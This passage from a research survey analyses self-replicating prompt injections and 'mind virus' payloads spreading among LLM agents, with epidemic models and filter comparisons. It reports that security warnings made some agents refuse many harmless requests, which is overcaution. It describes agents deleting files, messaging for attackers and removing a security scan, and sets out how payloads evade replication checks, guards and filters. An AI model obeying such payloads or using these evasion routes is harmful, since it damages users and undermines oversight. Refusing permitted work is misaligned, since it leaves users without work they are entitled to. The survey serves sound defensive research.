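| Files | Deleted a folder of reports, then copied the injection into a file |
| Slack | Followed a trail of messages, sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection |

In another example, a false notice led an agent to remove a security scan from a build script, the file that controls how a program is assembled. All of these incidents happened in simulated tools during training and evaluation, and OpenAI observed no effects outside them.

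Cross credits the discoveries to GPT-Red. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report, credits the email and file attacks to a model of the GPT-Red type built on GPT-5.4-mini, which was attacking another version of GPT-5.4-mini. It credits the Slack attack to GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and says the target was also GPT-5.5. If that is right, a general model in an ordinary coding tool found a self-replicating injection, so finding one doesn't require a secret model trained to attack.

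Each published example shows one agent copying an injection, which is only the first half of a hop. None shows a second agent reading the copy and obeying it. Cohen and colleagues' chains of 20 email assistants are much better evidence that a payload can keep spreading, although those chains used older models. Neither news report gives a success rate for the new injections, so the finding shows that such injections exist for current models but not how common they are.

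In the email example, Virtual Donkey would probably flag a reply that contains the whole original message, because the overlap would be very high. But it would probably also flag a legitimate reply that quotes the original, as DonkeyRail did with most quotations in Xiao's test. Many email programs quote the original message automatically, so in some mailboxes the payload could travel without the model copying anything.

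OpenAI has since made self-reproduction one of the goals in GPT-Red's training. CBINEWS reports that the company expects its future models to resist self-replicating injections better because they will have encountered them in training. The July figures for GPT-5.6 Sol don't report self-replicating prompts separately, so they can't be used to check that expectation. A good follow-up would reward the attacker only if a second agent, with a different task, also obeyed the copy. Otherwise, training may teach models to resist text that is easy to copy but would have stopped spreading at the next agent anyway.

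### Whether copying makes the attacker's job harder

A self-replicating prompt must do everything an ordinary injection does and also survive copying. Fewer texts should meet both requirements, so an attacker should need more attempts to find one.

The LLMail-Inject contest offers some indirect evidence. It did not require emails to copy themselves, but every attack had to meet several requirements in sequence. The table tracks the main-phase submissions that reached the model.

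| Stage | Not flagged by a detector | Flagged by a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the model | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Made the assistant use its email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Also had the right address | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Also had the right content | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Fewer than 1% of submissions met every requirement. Flagged emails made the assistant use its tool 19% of the time, compared with 4% for unflagged emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between evading detection and controlling the model. Blunt orders are easy for the model to obey, but they are also easy to detect. The comparison is rough, though, because the two groups came from a mix of teams, levels and defenses, and some unflagged emails may have been half-hearted attempts.

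The last requirement is the most like copying, since the assistant had to write particular text into its message. Among emails that already had the right address, 49% of the unflagged ones and 75% of the flagged ones also produced the right content. So the assistant often failed to include even the right word or number, and failed more often with the emails that escaped detection. A payload of several hundred words gives a model more to get wrong, but repeating text it has in front of it may be easier than finding a figure in another email.

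Lee and Tiwari compared attacks with and without self-replication more directly. The self-replicating attacks did only slightly worse, and only at data theft along longer chains. But Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand and fixed them in advance, so the comparison doesn't measure how much longer an attacker would have to search for a prompt that also copies itself.

The extra search probably wouldn't stop a determined attacker. Morris II kept copying itself for ten hops without any help. AgentWorm's links avoid most of the problem because each agent downloads a fresh original. When OpenAI added copying to its attackers' goals, the attackers still found injections that worked in simulation.

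Needing more attempts hinders people more than programs. If one in ten injections that beat the judging model also copied itself reliably, the average successful team would need about 5,400 attempts instead of 536. Most contest teams would have given up long before that, but it might not be much of an obstacle for a program that can test injections in a simulator.

Having to copy the payload probably constrains an attacker most when the defense uses a replication check, because the payload must then change at each hop and still work. Cohen and colleagues did not test Virtual Donkey against an adaptive attacker. Xiao's eight missed cases show that such payloads exist, but not how many attempts an attacker would need to find one that lasts for ten hops.

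If companies used different filters, a worm's author would also have to tune a single payload, before release, to get past every filter it would meet, whereas the author of an ordinary injection can tune it to one target. The contest's combined defense posed a similar problem, and about half as many teams beat it as beat the judging model alone. If every company used the same filter, the worm's author would only have to tune the payload to that one.

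A direct test of how much harder copying makes an attack would run the same attacker against the same defense twice, with the same budget each time. In one run, the attack would succeed if the first agent carried out the harmful task. In the other, the second and third agents, each doing a different job, would also have to obey the copies they received. The test would then compare the number of attempts before the first success in each run.

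## Mind viruses, and warnings given to the agents

A prompt can also spread without exact copying, if each agent accepts the idea behind it and explains it to the next. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, working at Anthropic and in its fellowship program, studied this kind of spread in *Mind Viruses* (2026). They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads any agent that adopts it to pass it on. In their experiments, agents spread mind viruses by persuading one another in ordinary conversation.

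### A coding team and a chain of agents

In one setting, six agents work on a shared software project. Each agent takes tasks from a queue, edits shared files, keeps private notes in a memory file and can message the other agents. One agent starts out infected because the researchers put the idea and the urge to spread it into its system prompt. That agent can only send messages.

The researchers tested four ideas. They treated concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems as benign, and the dominance of one country over others and the dominance of AI over humans as harmful.

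After 30 turns, the software notifies each agent that it is about to lose its context and gives it one last turn to write down what matters to it. A judging model then scores the memory file from 0 to 3. Only a 3 counts as an infection, and repeating what another agent said isn't enough for a 3. In the whale version, for example, the agent has to develop its own arguments or plan its own project.

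The other setting is a chain in which agents meet in pairs. Each agent gets ten turns and can send messages to its partner. The software then deletes the conversation, so an infection survives only if the agent has written it into its files, such as SOUL.md, the persona file borrowed from OpenClaw. Agents infected in one round meet clean agents in the next, and the share of clean agents that become infected gives the chance of infection per meeting.

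The chain experiments also included payloads that carried a specific task instead of an ideology. The four tasks were creating a text file that advertises a cryptocurrency, secretly altering a programming tool, deleting files from the user's home directory, and running an install script from an unknown source.

It's hard to guess which wording will spread, so the researchers used an evolutionary search. Kimi K2.5, a language model, usually rewrote the payloads. The researchers scored how well each version spread and used the best ones in the next round.

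### What affected the spread

Whether an idea spread depended heavily on the model. In the coding team, the idea of AI dominance infected agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The benign ideas spread much more widely.

In the chain, Sonnet 4.6 resisted every payload that carried a task. Even when the researchers put the payload into an agent's SOUL.md, the agent deleted it and warned its partner. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, because the search had tuned the payloads to those two models. But a separate search for payloads that would work on Sonnet 4.6 also failed.

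Harmful ideologies spread less well than benign ones. Haiku 4.5 never spread the harmful ones, but it spread all four tasks, including the one that deletes files. The successful payloads presented the task as useful, which may be easier for a single action than for a belief in AI supremacy. The search found no payload that made Haiku 4.5 steal secrets.

Infected agents didn't always do much damage. On Gemini 3 Flash, agents that adopted the idea of AI dominance often dropped their assigned work, wrote manifestos and discussed "purging" colleagues who hadn't joined. In just 1 of 20 trials, they went as far as sending commands to the cloud system that hosted them.

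Spread also depended on the shape of the network. When the infected agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to pass the payload to the rest, the payload usually failed at the second hop. These payloads had evolved in a team where the infected agent could message everyone, so spreading had never required a second hop. Payloads that evolved in a chain of agents could survive ten hops or more.

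Agents without a task or a defined persona were the easiest to infect. Giving agents coding work reduced the spread, mainly because infected agents kept working on their project files and did not pass the payload on. This protection is fragile because it depends on the agent being busy.

The next table shows what happened when agents tried to infect others with a task, depending on where they had stored the payload.

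| Where the agent stored the payload | Share of infected agents | Next agent infected | Agent failed to pass it on | Next agent failed to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, placed there by the researchers | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| SOUL.md, written by the agent | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the gap between SOUL.md and other files comes from agents that never passed the payload on. The software loads SOUL.md automatically, but an agent has to open other files and take their contents seriously. Making SOUL.md read-only might therefore slow a mind virus considerably, though an attacker could then evolve payloads for ordinary files.

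Outside these settings, the viruses spread poorly. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched about 700,000 posts from Moltbook, a social network for agents, and identified roughly 2,000 attempts to start something like a mind virus, but found no clear case that kept spreading from agent to agent. In a local copy of the site, some posts infected a first agent, but that agent's own posts were too diluted to infect another. A script that overwrote SOUL.md directly was the only partial success, and it is closer to an ordinary computer virus than to persuasion.

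### What persuasion means for filters

An agent that accepts an idea may restate it in its own words, which would lower the text-overlap scores that Virtual Donkey relies on. In the chain, ideological payloads often kept spreading while their content changed. A case for AI rights became a promise among agents to treat each other as real, and a payload about American dominance became a note about the agents' dependence on Linux computers.

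This drift is also a problem for the attacker, who presumably wants to spread a particular idea. The evolutionary search partly solved it by producing payloads that included instructions for agents to copy the text word for word. Those payloads would be easier for a replication check to catch.

The researchers followed the four task payloads for 20 hops and measured how many short sequences of words still matched the original. Two payloads mostly stayed identical, while the other two drifted. A replication check covers only one hop at a time, so a text that changes slightly at each hop could trigger the check at every hop and still be unrecognizable after 20.

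Some altered versions infected more agents than the original did. The changes included crediting the text to a named agent and softening an order into a suggestion. Both could make a payload look less like an attack, and neither required further work from an attacker. However, the researchers cleared every file except SOUL.md between hops, so the same changes might not help in a normal system.

Correct labels didn't prevent the spread either. Every message in both settings arrived with its sender's name, much as in LLM Tagging. The researchers never removed the names, so their results don't show whether the names helped. Infections fell substantially when the researchers changed the system's description of the conversation to tell agents that they had joined an agent network and would meet strangers there. This fits Han's finding that a label works better when it indicates how much the model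 should trust the sender.

A guard model might look for vocabulary typical of mind viruses. About 93% of the evolved payloads described a "protocol", and 99% dealt with consciousness or persistence. But payloads that Kimi K2.5 wrote without any selection contained most of these themes about as often, so the themes partly reflect how language models depict a mind virus. When the researchers removed the themes, the harmful ideologies generally spread less well, but the task payloads spread about as well overall. A filter trained on this vocabulary would probably catch careless attackers but miss anyone who edited the text.

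The instruction to spread is harder to remove. In the experiments, a payload died out unless it clearly told agents to pass it on, so a guard model could look for that instruction. *Thought Virus* (2026) describes an exception, a hidden bias given to one agent through subliminal prompting, in which text shifts a model's preferences without stating them. The bias weakened as it spread through a network of six agents but didn't disappear. A guard model looking for instructions would find little to flag in those messages.

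Papadopoulos and colleagues did not run a replication check or a guard model, so the effects on those filters are inferred. They observed the rewording and tested the removal of typical vocabulary. They used the sender's name throughout but did not measure its effect.

### A short warning and an attempt to defeat it

The most effective defense in the study was a paragraph added to the end of an agent's SOUL.md. It says that some agents carry "mind viruses", meaning thoughts or goals that try to spread themselves, and asks the agent to help stop them. It also tells the agent to refuse any request to do something and pass it on to the next agent.

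A model wrote the warning paragraph in one attempt, and the researchers didn't refine it. The warning completely stopped the four task payloads. In many cases the warned agent also persuaded its infected partner to clean up its SOUL.md. This side effect is useful, but it relies on the same weakness as the virus, which is that an agent will rewrite its core instructions because another agent told it to.

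The researchers then tried to evolve payloads that could get past the warning. They ran the search for 15 generations against Haiku 4.5 and tested more than 150 payloads. The model that rewrote the payloads had access to the full conversations, which showed why each attempt had failed. None of the payloads spread beyond one hop, and most failed to persuade even the first agent. In a few cases an agent carried out the task but refused to pass it on.

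That makes the result much stronger than a static test, but 150 payloads is small compared with the hundreds of attempts that successful teams needed on average against the judging model in the LLMail-Inject contest. Kimi K2.5 also had no collection of proven jailbreaks, and it tended to write payloads that openly asked agents to spread them, which is what the warning describes. The researchers acknowledge that a payload built around a jailbreak might get past the warning.

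The search covered only one model and only payloads with a task. It is therefore unknown how well the warning works against an adaptive attacker who targets Gemini 3 Flash, which was more susceptible to harmful ideas, or who spreads ideologies on any model.

### Safety rules from OpenClaw users

*AgentWorm* reports a much weaker effect from written instructions. Its researchers collected safety rules that OpenClaw users had published and tested them at three levels, each of which included the rules from the level before:

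- **Level 1** asks for general caution, such as checking with the user before acting and treating links as potentially hostile.
- **Level 2** says that web pages, emails and other people's messages are data, not instructions.
- **Level 3** forbids the agent to change its own configuration files because of a message, a web page or a skill.

The table shows how often the worm completed its whole cycle on four models. Each level had 180 trials.

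| Route | No rules | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web link | 54% | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| Skill | 81% | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Direct text | 59% | 55% | 40% | 35% |
| All routes | 65% | 55% | 53% | 37% |

The overall difference between Levels 1 and 2 is about three trials, so telling agents to treat outside text as data may have added nothing. The apparent increase for skills at Level 2 could also be chance, since each figure comes from only 60 trials. Level 3 clearly lowered the worm's success rate, but it stayed above a third.

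Few people use rules this specific. The researchers examined 393 SOUL.md templates that users had shared and found that 55% contained no security instructions and fewer than five had rules like those at Level 3.

### Why one warning worked and the rules didn't

*AgentWorm* attributes the failures mainly to the payload's position inside a trusted file. In the researchers' records, models read the safety rule and the payload in the same configuration file, gave them equal weight, and followed the payload because its steps were more concrete.

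This explains why an agent keeps obeying a payload it has already saved, but not why it saved the payload in the first place, which Level 3 explicitly forbids. Mind viruses also rely on a trusted file, but warned agents usually refused before writing anything to it. The explanation fits the skill route best, because its instructions come from an installed package, which may seem trustworthy from the start.

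The wording of the warning probably matters more. A worm can disguise a change to a configuration file as routine setup, and a message from a colleague may not seem like untrusted content. A request to pass something on is much harder to disguise, because the next agent has to understand it for the worm to keep spreading. The mind virus warning describes this kind of request directly, while none of the three levels of rules mentions it. The improvement from Level 2 to Level 3 also suggests that agents respond better to a rule that names the exact action to refuse.

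Differences between the models tested may account for part of the gap. *AgentWorm* tested its rules on Minimax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. The mind virus experiments relied mostly on Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and Haiku 4.5 refused every openly harmful ideology even without a warning. Both studies used DeepSeek-V3.2, but they can't be compared on it because *AgentWorm* doesn't report separate results for each model under the rules.

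Another difference is that AgentWorm could start over twice if a target refused, whereas a mind virus had only one meeting. On the four models without any rules, AgentWorm's first attempt succeeded about 47% of the time, and all three attempts together about 65%. If first attempts made up the same share of successes under Level 3, AgentWorm would have succeeded roughly 27% of the time without retries. That is still far above the result for the mind virus warning, so retries explain only part of the difference.

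In another respect, the mind virus warning faced the harder test, because the researchers optimized against it and still failed. The AgentWorm researchers didn't rewrite their fixed templates to defeat the rules, so their 37% could rise against an adaptive attacker.

Wording and choice of model are therefore the most likely explanations, but neither study separates their effects. An experiment could separate them by adding the mind virus warning to AgentWorm's agents and testing it on the same four models with the same number of retries.

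### Vaccines and the cost of suspicion

A warning can also make agents refuse legitimate requests. For example, a coordinator might ask an agent to adopt a new file format and tell the rest of the team, and this request would fit the mind virus warning's description of an attack. Papadopoulos and colleagues don't report how often warned agents refused harmless requests like this.

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured this drawback for other defenses. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager, a safety consultant and a technician that controls a robot. After the agents started work, the researchers sent one of them a malicious message meant to make the laboratory mix explosive chemicals. The message could reach the robot only if other agents passed it along.

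They compared two kinds of defense, each in a passive and an active version. One was a system prompt instruction to watch for attacks. The other, called a "vaccine", gave agents false memories of receiving a malicious request and refusing it. The passive versions only encouraged refusal, while the active versions also encouraged agents to alert their colleagues. Neither defense mentioned explosions.

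To measure the downside, the researchers gave agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many the agents followed. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models from 2024.

| Defense | Simulations without an explosion | Unusual harmless requests followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
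| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

With 180 simulations per defense, the active vaccine reduced the number of explosions from 42 to 18. It beat the instructions by only a few simulations, which could be due to chance. The difference in cooperation was much larger. Instructions made agents refuse many harmless requests, while vaccines barely changed average cooperation.

The problem is clearest in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With active instructions, none of its 36 simulations ended in an explosion, but it followed only 17% of the harmless requests, down from 92%. Counting only explosions would have made this defense look perfect. With the active vaccine, 94% of the same model's simulations ended without an explosion, up from 81% with no defense, and cooperation stayed at 92%.

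Results varied between models. On GPT-3.5, both kinds of instructions led to more explosions than no defense. The passive vaccine did nothing for GPT-4o mini, with half of the simulations still ending in an explosion, but the active vaccine cut that share to 14%. A company would have to test a vaccine on its own model before relying on it.

An example may work better than a general instruction because it shows the model what a malicious request looks like. An instruction to be alert doesn't specify what counts as suspicious, so the model can easily treat an unusual request as suspicious. This would fit Han's finding that the memory of a single earlier task could strongly change whether an agent refused. Peigné and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

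Their explosion count is an imperfect measure of spread, because agents could pass on the malicious request without the robot acting on it. The researchers also classified the agents' behavior after the attack and found that both kinds of defense reduced the number of messages from compromised agents. Those agents usually reworded the malicious request instead of copying it, so a replication check might have missed much of the spread.

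The cooperation test has limits too. It used six unusual requests, and most requests at work are ordinary, so the instructions might do less harm in practice than they did on average in the test. It also measured whether individual agents complied, not whether the team finished its work.

This study used 12 fixed attack messages, so no attacker adapted to the vaccines, and both the attacks and the models are now old. The vaccines therefore look promising mainly because they preserved cooperation, while the mind virus warning has the better record against an attacker who knew about it. A combined test would expose vaccinated and warned agents to evolving payloads and to harmless requests that a colleague wants passed on.

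## How good a filter must be to stop an outbreak

Warnings, vaccines and filters can all make one agent less likely to infect another, but an outbreak may still continue more slowly. It ends only if new infections appear more slowly than people or software remove old ones. *AgentWorm* includes a simple model of this balance, which can be extended to estimate how much a filter would have to catch.

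### AgentWorm's epidemic model

The model uses three numbers:

- k, the number of other agents that each agent contacts per cycle (one round of interaction)
- s, the probability that an infected agent infects a clean one it contacts
- g, the share of infections that people or software clear per cycle

A cleared agent can become infected again. Early in an outbreak, when nearly every contact is clean, each infected agent infects k·s others per cycle, so one infection becomes 1 + k·s. A share 1 − g of these remains after clearing. The outbreak therefore grows if

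(1 − g)(1 + k·s) > 1

or, after taking logarithms,

ln(1 + k·s) > −ln(1 − g)

In the paper, k has an assumed value of 5 and s is 0.63, the average success rate in the experiments. With these values, k·s is 3.15 and the left side is ln 4.15, or about 1.42. The right side is about 0.05 if operators clear 5% of infections per cycle and 0.69 if they clear half, so the outbreak grows in both cases.

It eventually levels off because infected agents run out of clean contacts. The share of agents infected at that point is

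1 − [−ln(1 − g)] / ln(1 + k·s)

which gives 96% when operators clear 5% per cycle and 51% when they clear half. The paper concludes that cleaning up infected agents can't contain the worm on its own, and recommends sandboxing them.

### Adding a filter

The paper's model has no filter, so the following calculation is an addition to it. Suppose a filter catches a share d of payloads before the next agent reads them, and whether it catches one copy has no bearing on whether it catches another. The success rate s then becomes s(1 − d), and the outbreak stops growing if

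(1 − g)(1 + k·s(1 − d)) ≤ 1

Dividing by 1 − g and subtracting 1 gives

k·s(1 − d) ≤ g / (1 − g)

so the filter must catch at least

d = 1 − g / [(1 − g)·k·s]

If operators clear 5% of infections per cycle, this is

1 − 0.05 / (0.95 × 3.15) ≈ 0.983

and if they clear half, it is

1 − 0.5 / (0.5 × 3.15) ≈ 0.683

The filter has to catch about 98.3% of payloads when cleanup is slow, but only 68.3% when it is fast. With slow cleanup, an agent stays infected for about 20 cycles and would infect roughly 60 others if they were all clean, so the filter must stop all but one of those infections. With fast cleanup, the agent would infect only about three others.

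The next table shows what happens with weaker and stronger filters when operators clear 5% per cycle.

| Share of payloads caught | Agents infected once the outbreak levels off | Cycles for 1 infection to become 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 5 |
| 90% | 81% | 31 |
| 95% | 65% | 73 |
| 98% | 16% | About 700 |
| 99% | 0% | Never |

A filter that catches 90% of payloads barely changes the final size of the outbreak, but it slows the early growth about sixfold. The usefulness of this delay depends on the length of a cycle, which the model doesn't specify. Thirty-one cycles take half an hour if agents interact every minute, but a month if they interact once a day, which would probably be long enough for someone to notice the outbreak.

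The judging model's catch rates in the two phases of the LLMail-Inject contest, 99.4% and 96.5%, fall on either side of the 98.3% threshold. If they applied to a worm, the outbreak would die out at 99.4%, but about half of all agents would stay infected at 96.5%. Most other filters tested against people trying to beat them caught less than 96.5%.

### How far to trust the thresholds

The required catch rate depends on the assumed number of contacts. With 20 contacts per cycle instead of five, the filter would have to catch 99.6% of payloads with slow cleanup and 92.1% with fast cleanup.

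Here, s is probably too low because it leaves out agents that refuse the harmful task but still spread the worm ("asymptomatic carriers" in *AgentWorm*). *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) avoids this problem by tracking separately whether agents save, relay and execute injected text. Agents in *AgentWorm* passed the infection on in 73% of trials, on average across the five models. Using that rate instead raises the thresholds to 98.6% and 72.7%.

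Because the worm can retry twice, a filter may also have to catch three attempts per contact. If it has a 98.3% chance of catching each attempt, independent of the others, it would catch all three only 95% of the time.

Other simplifications make the outbreak look worse than it would be. In the model, every agent meets new agents at random, but real agents mostly talk to the same few others, which may already be infected. Real channels also carry ordinary messages, which should slow the spread, according to *AgentWorm*.

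The formula also assumes that the payloads a filter misses are as infectious as the ones it catches. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) supports this for ordinary injections. It tested two production detectors and found that the attacks they missed succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, compared with 37% to 46% for the attacks they caught. The detectors missed 53% to 68% of the successful attacks. In the LLMail-Inject contest, however, emails that escaped detection were much less likely to control the assistant. If worms behave like the contest emails, a somewhat weaker filter would be enough.

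### When a filter misses every copy

The calculation's weakest assumption is probably that misses are independent, because a filter that misses one copy of a payload may miss nearly all of them. As an extreme example, Hermes Agent's scanner caught all of AgentWorm's original payloads and none of the adapted ones. Its average catch rate on an equal mix of both would be 50%, which would be useless for predicting an outbreak of either kind.

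The same average can therefore lead to very different outbreaks. The next table compares three situations in which the average catch rate is 90%.

| Situation | Agents infected, 5% cleared per cycle | Agents infected, half cleared per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy has its own 10% chance of getting through | 81% | 0% |
| Every agent has the same filter, which always misses one payload in ten | 96% for a missed payload, otherwise 0% | 51% for a missed payload, otherwise 0% |
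| Agents are split equally among ten filters, and the payload gets past one of them | 8% | 0% |

When every agent has the same filter, whether it stops an outbreak depends entirely on which payload the attacker releases. If attackers chose payloads at random, nine outbreaks in ten would never start. But an attacker can test payloads beforehand and release one that the filter will miss at every agent.

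When agents run different filters, a payload that beats only one of them infects only the agents running that filter. Fast cleanup then ends the outbreak, because too few of an infected agent's contacts are vulnerable. If operators clear half of infections per cycle, four equally common filters would stop the payload. If they clear only 5%, it would take about 60, which no organization is likely to run.

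Research on ordinary software supports some variety. *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks* (2020) describes how attackers can use one flaw against many machines when they all run identical software. It cites earlier work showing that variety slows the spread of malware.

But variety doesn't always help. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, simulated attacks on networks with different mixes of software. They found that the benefit depends on how secure each version is, and that assuming the versions have unrelated flaws overstates how much work the attacker has to do. Mixing in weaker filters can also make an outbreak harder to stop. Suppose every agent has a filter that catches 99% of payloads independently, and a company replaces the filter on half the agents with one that catches 60%. If cleanup is slow, an outbreak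 that the stronger filter would have ended can now persist.

Two different filters may also share a weakness. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends checking whether agents share a base model, training data or instructions, because these similarities can make them fail together. The same checks apply to guard models.

### Combining filters on one message

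A company can also run several filters on every message, so that a payload gets through only if they all miss it. If two filters each miss 10% of payloads, together they will miss 1% (10% × 10%) only if their misses are unrelated.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If two filters have miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of payloads that both miss is

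p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where r is the correlation between their misses. If r is zero, only the product remains. If both filters miss 10% and r is 1, they miss exactly the same payloads, and the second filter adds nothing.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this correlation for filters that check an agent's proposed actions, such as running a command. The test included 560 actions that the filters should have blocked. One filter used 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

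| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if unrelated | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two judges missed the same action almost five times as often as multiplication predicts, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Yang converts such results into a number of independent filters. For two filters with the same miss rate, the calculation is

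ln(share both miss) / ln(miss rate) = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3

so the two judges together were worth about 1.3 independent filters. Using judges from different companies made little difference. A judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were also worth about 1.3 when Yang counted cases referred to a human as misses.

One probable reason is that some dangerous actions are hard for every language model to recognize. A fixed rule checks the text differently, so it can catch some that judges miss. Improving one filter doesn't necessarily improve the combination. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule filter's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

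Yang's result for rules and judges is encouraging, but it comes from a static test. An attacker who has read the rules can write an action that none of them matches, leaving only the judge to catch it. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in a set that focused on cloud services and other areas they were not written for. On another team's collection of risky commands, the misses of rules and judges overlapped considerably more than in the main test. Yang tested actions, not messages between agents, so the correlations could differ for filters used against self-replicating prompts.

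Alotaibi and Ahmed tested combinations of safeguards against an attacker who knew the defenses. They protected Vicuna-7B, an older open model, with seven safeguards, including a guard model, and used automated jailbreaks to try to make it answer harmful requests. Without the guard model, the other six let through 57% of attacks. The best of the six let through 65% alone, so the other five added little. The researchers had predicted 47%, the share of requests on which every one of the six had failed when attacked alone.

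Adding the guard model reduced the rate to 2%, but the guard alone had let through only 3%, and chance could explain the difference. The extra safeguards also made the model fail to answer many more harmless requests, 83% with all seven safeguards compared with 26% with the guard alone.

The guard's miss rate also depended on the attack. It let through 3% of attacks from one automated method and 19% from another, even though the second had about one-thirtieth of the first's search budget. These were jailbreaks rather than injections, but they show that treating a miss rate as a fixed property of a filter can be misleading.

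### Four controls in one system

Paul and Nandy reported at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 that four controls together cut the overall success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. They tested the controls on the same six-agent financial system they had used to measure the effect of signed messages.

- **Signed messages** let agents reject text from impostors.
- **Checks between agents** enforce the expected format and length, and use a small classifier to look for instructions.
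- **Limited tools** restrict each agent to what its role requires.
- **Traffic monitoring** looks for unusual recipients, volumes or sequences of messages.

Paul and Nandy tested 14 kinds of attack with 50 payloads each. The next table compares the measured result of combining the controls with the result expected if each control removed the same share of attacks as it did alone.

| Type of attack | No added controls | All four, if unrelated | All four, measured |
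|---|---|---|---|
| From the user's input | 19% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| From tools and documents | 43% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| From messages between agents | 31% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Through the coordinator | 28% | 1.3% | 3.4% |

The combined controls did better against three types of attack, and worse against the fourth, than multiplying their individual failure rates would predict. But each difference was only two to four payloads out of 150 to 200, so the experiment is too small to show whether the controls tend to fail together.

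The overall figure is also hard to reproduce. Averaging the last column over the 14 kinds of attack gives 3.2%, not the published 4.2%. The 4.2% matches the average of the first two rows, but the paper doesn't explain the calculation.

The controls added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second run of a task with 15 messages between agents. False alarms would be a bigger problem than the delay, because the classifier flags 2.3% of harmless messages. If it checked all 15 messages and its errors were independent, about 29% of harmless tasks would include at least one false alarm.

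Paul and Nandy revised their payloads to get past the agents' basic instructions, but not to get past the four controls. They warn that an adaptive attacker may do better and cite a review in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defenses.

An attack counted as successful if an agent did something outside its role, whether or not it passed the payload on. The success rates are therefore not values of s for a worm, but comparing them with the epidemic model's thresholds gives a sense of scale. With five contacts per cycle and 5% of infections cleared per cycle, s would have to fall to about 1.05% to stop an outbreak. The overall rate of 4.2% is four times that, and even the 1.2% rate for messages between agents is slightly too high. With half of infections cleared per cycle, s would only have to fall to 20%, so either rate would be low enough.

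### Replication checks, tags, marks and guards compared

No published test seems to have measured how often these four kinds of filter miss the same self-replicating prompt, but their weaknesses give some idea of which ones might work well together.

| Filter | What it detects or shows | What it tends to miss | Running cost | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication check | Output that repeats what the agent has just read | Reworded payloads and links to a payload | 8 to 38 ms per draft | None |
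| Tagging | The agent that wrote a message | Payloads sent by an infected agent under its own name | A few tokens per message | None |
| Marking | Which text is untrusted | Instructions that blend into a document, and copies that the next agent receives unmarked | Extra tokens, about a third more text with base64 | Yes. Optimized attacks succeeded 65% to 82% of the time on a Gemini model |
| Guard model | Text that resembles an attack | Plausible requests and unfamiliar wordings | About 15 ms for a small classifier, up to several seconds for a large model | Yes. At the contest's hardest level, 32% of teams beat a judging model and 60% beat Prompt Shields |

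Replication checks and tagging are hard to rank against guards and marks because they lack tests against adaptive attackers. Guards and marks have worse published results against such attackers partly because researchers have run those tests on them.

A replication check and a guard model are probably the most promising pair because each may catch worms the other misses. A guard might miss a polite request to include a paragraph in the next email, but the copied paragraph would raise the replication score. The replication check might miss a reworded copy that still resembles an attack closely enough for a guard to catch it. With a small classifier as the guard, both checks together would take well under a tenth of a second. But each would add its own false alarms, and Virtual Donkey alone could raise about 150 false alarms for every real worm.

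Both could also miss a worm that spreads by link, unless the guard checks the linked page when the next agent opens it.

Tagging and marking both rely on the agent to respect a label, so an argument that persuades the agent to disregard one label may also work on the other. Lee and Tiwari did not adapt an attack to the combination.
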